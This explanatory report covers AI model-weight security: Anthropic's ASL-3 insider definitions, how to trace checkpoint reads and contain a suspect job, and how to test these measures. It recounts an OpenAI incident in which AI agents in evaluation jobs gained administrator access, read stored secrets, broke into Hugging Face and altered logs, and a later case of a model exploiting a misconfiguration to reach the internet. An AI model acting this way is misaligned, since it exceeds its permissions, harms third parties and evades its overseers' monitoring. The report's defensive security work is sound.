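In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 new security controls, two of which limit what someone can do with weights.

Under Anthropic's two-party control, an employee who needs access to weights must use a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person. The permission expires automatically. Anthropic also requires extra reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially to less sensitive files.

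The second control limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. Anthropic called it preliminary and more experimental than the others, and published no rate. The company expects eventually to set the rate so low that stealing the weights without being noticed in time would be very difficult. Work on the limit had already helped Anthropic understand how data left its systems, and prepared it for the possibility of moving weights to isolated networks. When it announced these measures, Anthropic also promised to improve its defences against more sophisticated insiders.

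The description of two-party control leaves unclear whether submitting a job counts as access. In 2024, Anthropic planned to combine approval by several people with mandatory code review, but only for production code. A research job can load the same weights with code that never reaches production.

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and commits the company to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, though the details may change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, treats weight security as one measure that can block harmful actions by the company's own models.

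*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists ten controls on weights, including egress limits, approval by two people, and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud identities. Anthropic removed its caveats about six of the ten from the public version without identifying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limit covers every outbound route, or whether some jobs can read weights without a second person's approval.

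### Insiders defined by their access

The 2025 protections don't cover threats from every employee. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, reprinted in its ASL-3 report, distinguishes two kinds of insider risk by access to "systems that process model weights", regardless of skill or foreign backing. Basic insider risk comes from people without such access. Sophisticated insider risk comes from people who have persistent access or can request it for a limited time.

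Anthropic promised strong controls against basic insiders but excluded sophisticated insiders from the standard's scope. According to its list of changes, before version 2.2 it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders".

A training cluster processes model weights, and people who submit jobs can use the cluster for a limited time. If submitting a job counts as access, everyone who can run jobs there is a sophisticated insider. In the example company before its changes, the standard would exclude all 212 people who could read the checkpoint, so the company could meet the standard without defending the weights against any of them, even though most had ordinary research or engineering roles.

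If the standard excludes only people with explicit permission to read the weights, it excludes the six named in the bucket's rules. The other 206 are then basic insiders, and the company has promised strong protection against them. It can't keep that promise while each of them can copy the checkpoint through a job.

After the company's changes, the choice of definition matters much less, because only 14 people can read the checkpoint and six of them have explicit permission. But an inference service also processes weights, so read literally, the wording could still classify the 60 evaluators who only send it questions as sophisticated insiders. A clearer definition would cover only the checkpoint's effective readers.

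Anthropic hasn't said which of these readings it applies to job submission, and the example's numbers aren't estimates of its staff.

### The dispute over Anthropic's insider exclusion

The main published criticism concerns cloud companies rather than job submitters, but it depends on the same definition. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, posted it there in late 2025, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied.

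Habryka argued that Anthropic was probably violating its own policy, which promised protection against corporate espionage teams, by sending its weights to data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If an executive at one of these companies ordered a theft, Habryka argued, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines and could probably extract the weights. Habryka thought such an attempt unlikely, with about a 6 percent chance that any of the three would consider it worth the risk within a year, but objected that Anthropic had made a specific promise and wasn't keeping it.

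Clinton answered that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. According to Habryka, Clinton later added that the May 2025 change excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with the criticism. Habryka objected that most people would take "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. If the word also covered everyone at a cloud company who had access to the machines, the exclusion would apply to 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 that readers of the policy had expected.

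Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, defended the broader use of "insider" and doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners. He was mainly concerned about individuals and small terrorist groups obtaining the weights. But he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and didn't know why the policy referred to systems that process them. He believed Anthropic was well protected against cloud staff who could reach the machines but weren't authorised to access the weights, and offered to push for clearer wording.

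Another participant pointed out that Amazon designs its servers so that even its own staff can't read customers' data, and that an outside security firm had found no gaps in this design. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited physical access have a long record of defeating such protections. Neither side had tested the machines that hold Claude's weights, so the exchange doesn't establish whether cloud staff could steal the weights.

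It does show that two well-informed readers, one of them at Anthropic, disagreed about whom the exclusion covered. Karnofsky's reading makes sense for a technician who has physical access to a server but can't log in. It works badly for a researcher whose jobs load the weights every day but who has no explicit permission to read them.

Another comment in the discussion raised a problem with excluding insiders at all. The policy promises protection against criminal groups, which often break in by taking over an employee's account. A company that leaves its submitters out of scope therefore still has to secure the jobs their accounts can run.

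Anthropic has since set a more demanding goal for the whole industry. In its 2026 policy, it recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should show that even malicious insiders with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, couldn't use that AI to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting this goal alone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, its ASL-3 protections did not yet cover sophisticated insiders or state attackers with previously unknown exploits. Anthropic stated that no frontier developer could yet meet the higher standard.

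## Tracing checkpoint reads to people and containing a bad job

Even with strict limits on code and outgoing data, some people can still misuse a job, so a company needs to be able to trace a checkpoint read to the person whose job made it and stop that job quickly. Ordinary logs make tracing difficult. The storage log usually records the service account that read a file, while the scheduler's log records the person who submitted a job, and often nothing connects the two entries. When 180 people could run jobs under the example company's training account, the storage log entry would have been the same whichever of them had read the checkpoint.

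This attribution gap is smaller on Slurm, where a job normally runs under its submitter's UID. It widens again if a team shares an account or if the job reads a bucket using the machine's role.

### Fields that connect a read to a submitter

To close the gap, a company needs records from three places:

| Record | Fields it needs |
|---|---|
| Storage | Time, job identity, credential ID, file, amount of data, machine address, and whether the read succeeded |
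| Credential issuer | Times of issue and expiry, credential ID, job identity, and the pod or job that received the credential |
| Scheduler | Job ID, submitter, job identity, pods and machines, times of submission, start and end, fingerprint of the code, and the checkpoints named in the request |

The credential issuer's record is the easiest to overlook. A Kubernetes token identifies its pod, but the cloud credential the job gets in exchange may identify only the service account. Without the issuer's record, an investigator has to match machine addresses and times, which may leave several possible jobs because one machine can run many jobs and clusters reuse pods' addresses.

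Amazon's and Google's storage services don't record individual file reads in their audit logs unless the company turns that logging on. On Kubernetes, the audit log can show who created a Job, but the job controller creates the pod, so the company also has to record which Job each pod came from. It should copy these records out of the cluster, since the cluster may delete its record of a finished job long before anyone suspects a theft.

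All the machines need synchronised clocks and should record times in the same time zone. The submission time can't replace the start time, because a job may wait in the queue for days. If an AI agent submitted the job, the record should name both the agent and the person who gave it the task.

### A worked example with two jobs

Suppose the training account is called "trainer" and two people's jobs use it on the same morning. Model A, the company's best model, has 2 terabytes of weights, and Model B has 20 gigabytes. The entries below are invented examples from all three records.

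| Time (UTC) | Record | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:02:10 | Scheduler | Job 5501 starts as "trainer" in pod P1. Submitter: mchen. Checkpoint requested: Model A |
| 09:02:31 | Credential issuer | Credential C1 goes to pod P1 |
| 09:03:05 | Storage | "trainer" reads 2 TB of Model A with C1 |
| 09:40:12 | Scheduler | Job 5502 starts as "trainer" in pod P2. Submitter: asingh. Checkpoint requested: Model B |
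| 09:40:30 | Credential issuer | Credential C2 goes to pod P2 |
| 09:41:07 | Storage | "trainer" reads 2 TB of Model A with C2 |

The 09:41 read of Model A used credential C2, which belongs to pod P2. That pod ran job 5502, which asingh submitted to work on Model B. The job read a hundred times as much data as Model B contains, from a checkpoint that its request didn't mention. Without the credential IDs, the storage log would show only that "trainer" read Model A twice. If both jobs were still running, the times wouldn't identify which one made the 09:41 read, because job 5501 might have crashed and loaded its checkpoint again.

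This identifies an account but doesn't prove that its owner stole anything. Someone else might have taken over asingh's account, changed a library that the job loads, or opened a session in the pod after the job started. The investigator should check the login records, the code's fingerprint and the session log before drawing a conclusion. Asking asingh may be quicker, but it could warn a thief while the job is still running.

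The method fails if one pod runs code for many people, as on a long-running Ray cluster. The company then needs a separate record of who submitted each piece of work to Ray. If it can't get one, it should prevent that cluster from reading valuable checkpoints.

### Reads that deserve an alert

A read can be suspicious even if the storage rules allow it. The company can compare each read with the job's request and with the checkpoint's history:

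| Read that raises an alert | Common innocent cause | Theft that the alert misses |
|---|---|---|
| A job reads a checkpoint that its declared task doesn't need | A researcher added a comparison and forgot to update the request | The thief names the checkpoint in the request |
| An identity reads a checkpoint for the first time | A new project has started | The thief uses an identity that reads the checkpoint every day |
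| A job reads far more data than its model contains | The job crashed and restarted several times | The thief reads the checkpoint only once |
| A credential reads a checkpoint when its job isn't running | A clock is wrong | The thief copies the weights while the job is running |

The first of these alerts works only if each request names its checkpoints in a form that software can compare with the storage log. A free-text description such as "safety evaluation" isn't enough. Admission control can reject requests that leave the checkpoint field empty.

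A company could also store a decoy, a file that looks like a valuable checkpoint but that no job needs. Backup and search software may read it, but any other read is worth investigating. OpenAI has announced "deception-based tripwires" for its research environment but has not said whether they include decoy checkpoints. A decoy works best against someone searching storage for anything valuable and won't detect a thief who already knows which file to take.

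### False alarms and missed thefts

Routine training traffic includes very large reads. With the optimizer's state, Model A's full checkpoint might be 10 terabytes, five times the size of its weights. A run that crashes three times in a day reads 30 terabytes as it restarts. An evaluation that starts 16 copies of the model may read 32 terabytes of weights. An alert set at twice the size of the weights would flag both jobs.

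A better limit is the checkpoint's actual size times the number of copies the job is supposed to load, times the number of times it has started. The alert also has to add up all of a job's reads, because a large checkpoint may consist of thousands of files, and a limit on individual reads would miss a job that opened every file once.

Even an accurate rule can produce more alerts than people can investigate. If 2,000 jobs a day read checkpoints and the rule wrongly flags 1 percent of them, the security team gets 20 false alarms a day, which take five hours to investigate at 15 minutes each. Over a year the team would get 7,300 false alarms and perhaps not see a single theft, and staff would probably start closing alerts without looking closely. The company can reduce the number of false alarms by checking automatically for known causes, such as a recorded crash, and by limiting the strictest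 rules to its most valuable checkpoints.

None of these alerts would catch a researcher who copies Model A from the memory of a job that is supposed to load it. To catch this theft, the company has to watch what leaves the cluster. The alerts can also miss a job that loads cached weights from its machine's local disk, because that read may not appear in the central storage log.

### The order of response

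Once responders have good reason to suspect a job, they should take these steps in order:

1. Stop the job and cancel the submitter's other waiting jobs. On Kubernetes, responders need to stop the Job itself, because its controller may replace a pod that they delete. If they can immediately cut the machine off from every network, they can preserve its memory as evidence. They shouldn't leave the job connected while they collect evidence.
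2. Revoke the credentials of the job's identity. Disabling the account may not be enough, since some services accept an existing token until it expires. A rule at the storage system that denies the identity all access is often faster. Responders also have to replace any other credentials the job could read, including keys that can create new credentials.
3. Find every checkpoint the identity could read, including backups, converted copies and cached files. The storage log shows which ones it did read, so those come first. If the job gained administrator rights, responders shouldn't rely on the log to rule out the others.
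4. Move those copies to storage with new permissions, or encrypt them again with a new key. Some systems encrypt a file with one key and then encrypt that key with another. Changing only the outer key doesn't help if the thief already has the inner one.
5. Review everyone who could have submitted the job or changed its code. The list should date from when the job ran.

If responders moved the checkpoints first, a job with working credentials might be able to read them in their new location. If they revoked the credentials but left the job running, it could still send out weights it had already loaded.

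In the second step, revoking "trainer" would stop every job that needs to read a checkpoint under that shared account, including those of 11 innocent people after the example company's changes. If each job had its own credential, responders could revoke only the suspicious one, provided the storage system can check for revoked credentials. In the fourth step, encrypting 300 checkpoints of 10 terabytes each at 10 gigabytes per second takes about three and a half days, so responders may need to block access to all of them first. Moving or encrypting the files does not recover copies already taken out.

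### OpenAI's incident of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's evaluation jobs gained administrator access to a research cluster and reached stored credentials. According to OpenAI's technical report, a security tool flagged unusual activity by internal identities at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. By 14:43, the agents had read 956 stored secrets. Responders took their first step at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, when they began stopping the evaluation runs.

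An earlier alert, on 27 June, had led responders to an evaluation run, but the on-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It resumed the evaluations on 7 July, and the agents had regained unauthorised internet access by the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reported that an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission as early as May. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

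Attribution was also slow. The agents had broken into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI didn't know this until a week later. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials during its own investigation, which helped the companies conclude that they were probably investigating the same incident.

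By design, many of OpenAI's research jobs shared one credential for installing software, so a log that recorded only that credential couldn't have shown which job was using it. OpenAI removed the credential from new jobs on 5 and 6 July.

The incident also shows why logs need protection from the jobs they describe. The secrets the agents read included credentials for the security tool's sensors. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that agents altered some activity logs they could reach. The investigators examined transcripts covering 7 to 13 July and didn't find that the agents had changed the transcripts' original source.

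#### Locking down the checkpoints

OpenAI also had to contain the models that had driven the agents. By 23 July, its staff had reported that all jobs using the affected family of research models had stopped and that the weights were locked down. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the main model and the models derived from it. OpenAI (2026) announced on 28 July that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it.

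On 29 July, six days after the lockdown, responders found and shut down one more checkpoint from the same family, which OpenAI described as "low-traffic". A search that starts with running jobs or recent reads can easily miss such a checkpoint, so responders need a list of copies that doesn't depend on how often anyone uses them. OpenAI isolated the family's checkpoints in restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original research locations, and began changing the checkpoints' encryption keys.

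OpenAI's technical report doesn't state whether the agents read any stored checkpoint, or whether the credentials they reached would have let them. The lockdown doesn't settle this either, because OpenAI had good reason to restrict models that had attacked other computers, whether or not anyone had copied their weights. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research did an outside review, but Greenblatt explains that its agreed scope excluded the extent of the security compromise. The incident is therefore evidence that evaluation jobs can reach powerful credentials and that finding every checkpoint takes time, but not that weights leaked.

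### Changes at OpenAI since the incident

OpenAI has reduced standing privileges and removed shared services that might be vulnerable. It requires high-risk code to run inside virtual machines, with separate network restrictions around each sandbox and around the cluster, so that one failure shouldn't expose everything else. It is also establishing a common baseline for monitoring identities, networks and cluster management, and adding sensors to individual machines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the measures for more capable models also included stronger protection and encryption of weights.

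OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts from its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this rule had applied to the 12:03 alert on 19 July, staff would have paused the activity by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. But that alert came from a different tool, and staff might not have given it the highest severity.

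OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favorable, because OpenAI already knew about this incident when it improved the monitoring. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models.

Later evidence suggests that detection has improved but isolation still fails sometimes. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reports that monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The article also describes Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to halt a job. If Control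 Room becomes unavailable, output from the most capable research models stops too. Thirty-five seconds is fast, but stopping output is only the first step of the response. OpenAI hasn't published how long it takes to revoke a job's credentials, or what share of checkpoint reads it can trace to a person.

### Measures a reviewer can check

A reviewer can test tracing and containment without waiting for an incident:

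| Measure | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Share of checkpoint reads traced to a person | Pick 200 recent reads at random and trace each one to a named submitter |
| Time from alert to stopped job | Run a harmless test job that triggers a real alert, and time the response |
| Time to revoke a job identity | Have a test job read a marker file every ten seconds, then time how long its reads keep succeeding after the order to revoke |
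| Time to find every exposed checkpoint | Name one job identity and ask responders for all the copies it can read |
| Share of suspicious reads detected | Make harmless test reads that break each alert's rule, and count the alerts |
| False alarms per day | Count the alerts that staff closed as innocent, and recheck a sample |

If the reviewer traces all 200 sampled reads, they can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than 1.5 percent of reads are untraceable. A read should count as traced only if the name belongs to one person, not to a team account. The most valuable checkpoint needs its own sample, because a random sample from the whole company may contain few or none of its reads.

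The revocation test should continue after the first refused read, because a job may hold several credentials or request a new one. The reviewer should also start a second job under the same identity and retry the read from another machine. The reviewer should record the time from the revocation order until no credential for that identity can read the marker.

For the search test, the reviewer can ask a storage owner to place a small labelled marker where people often keep old checkpoints, such as a backup or a former employee's project folder, under access rules that let the identity read it. Responders should find it without being told where it is. The alert on 19 July came on a Sunday, so at least one of these tests should take place at night or on a weekend, with only the usual on-call staff.
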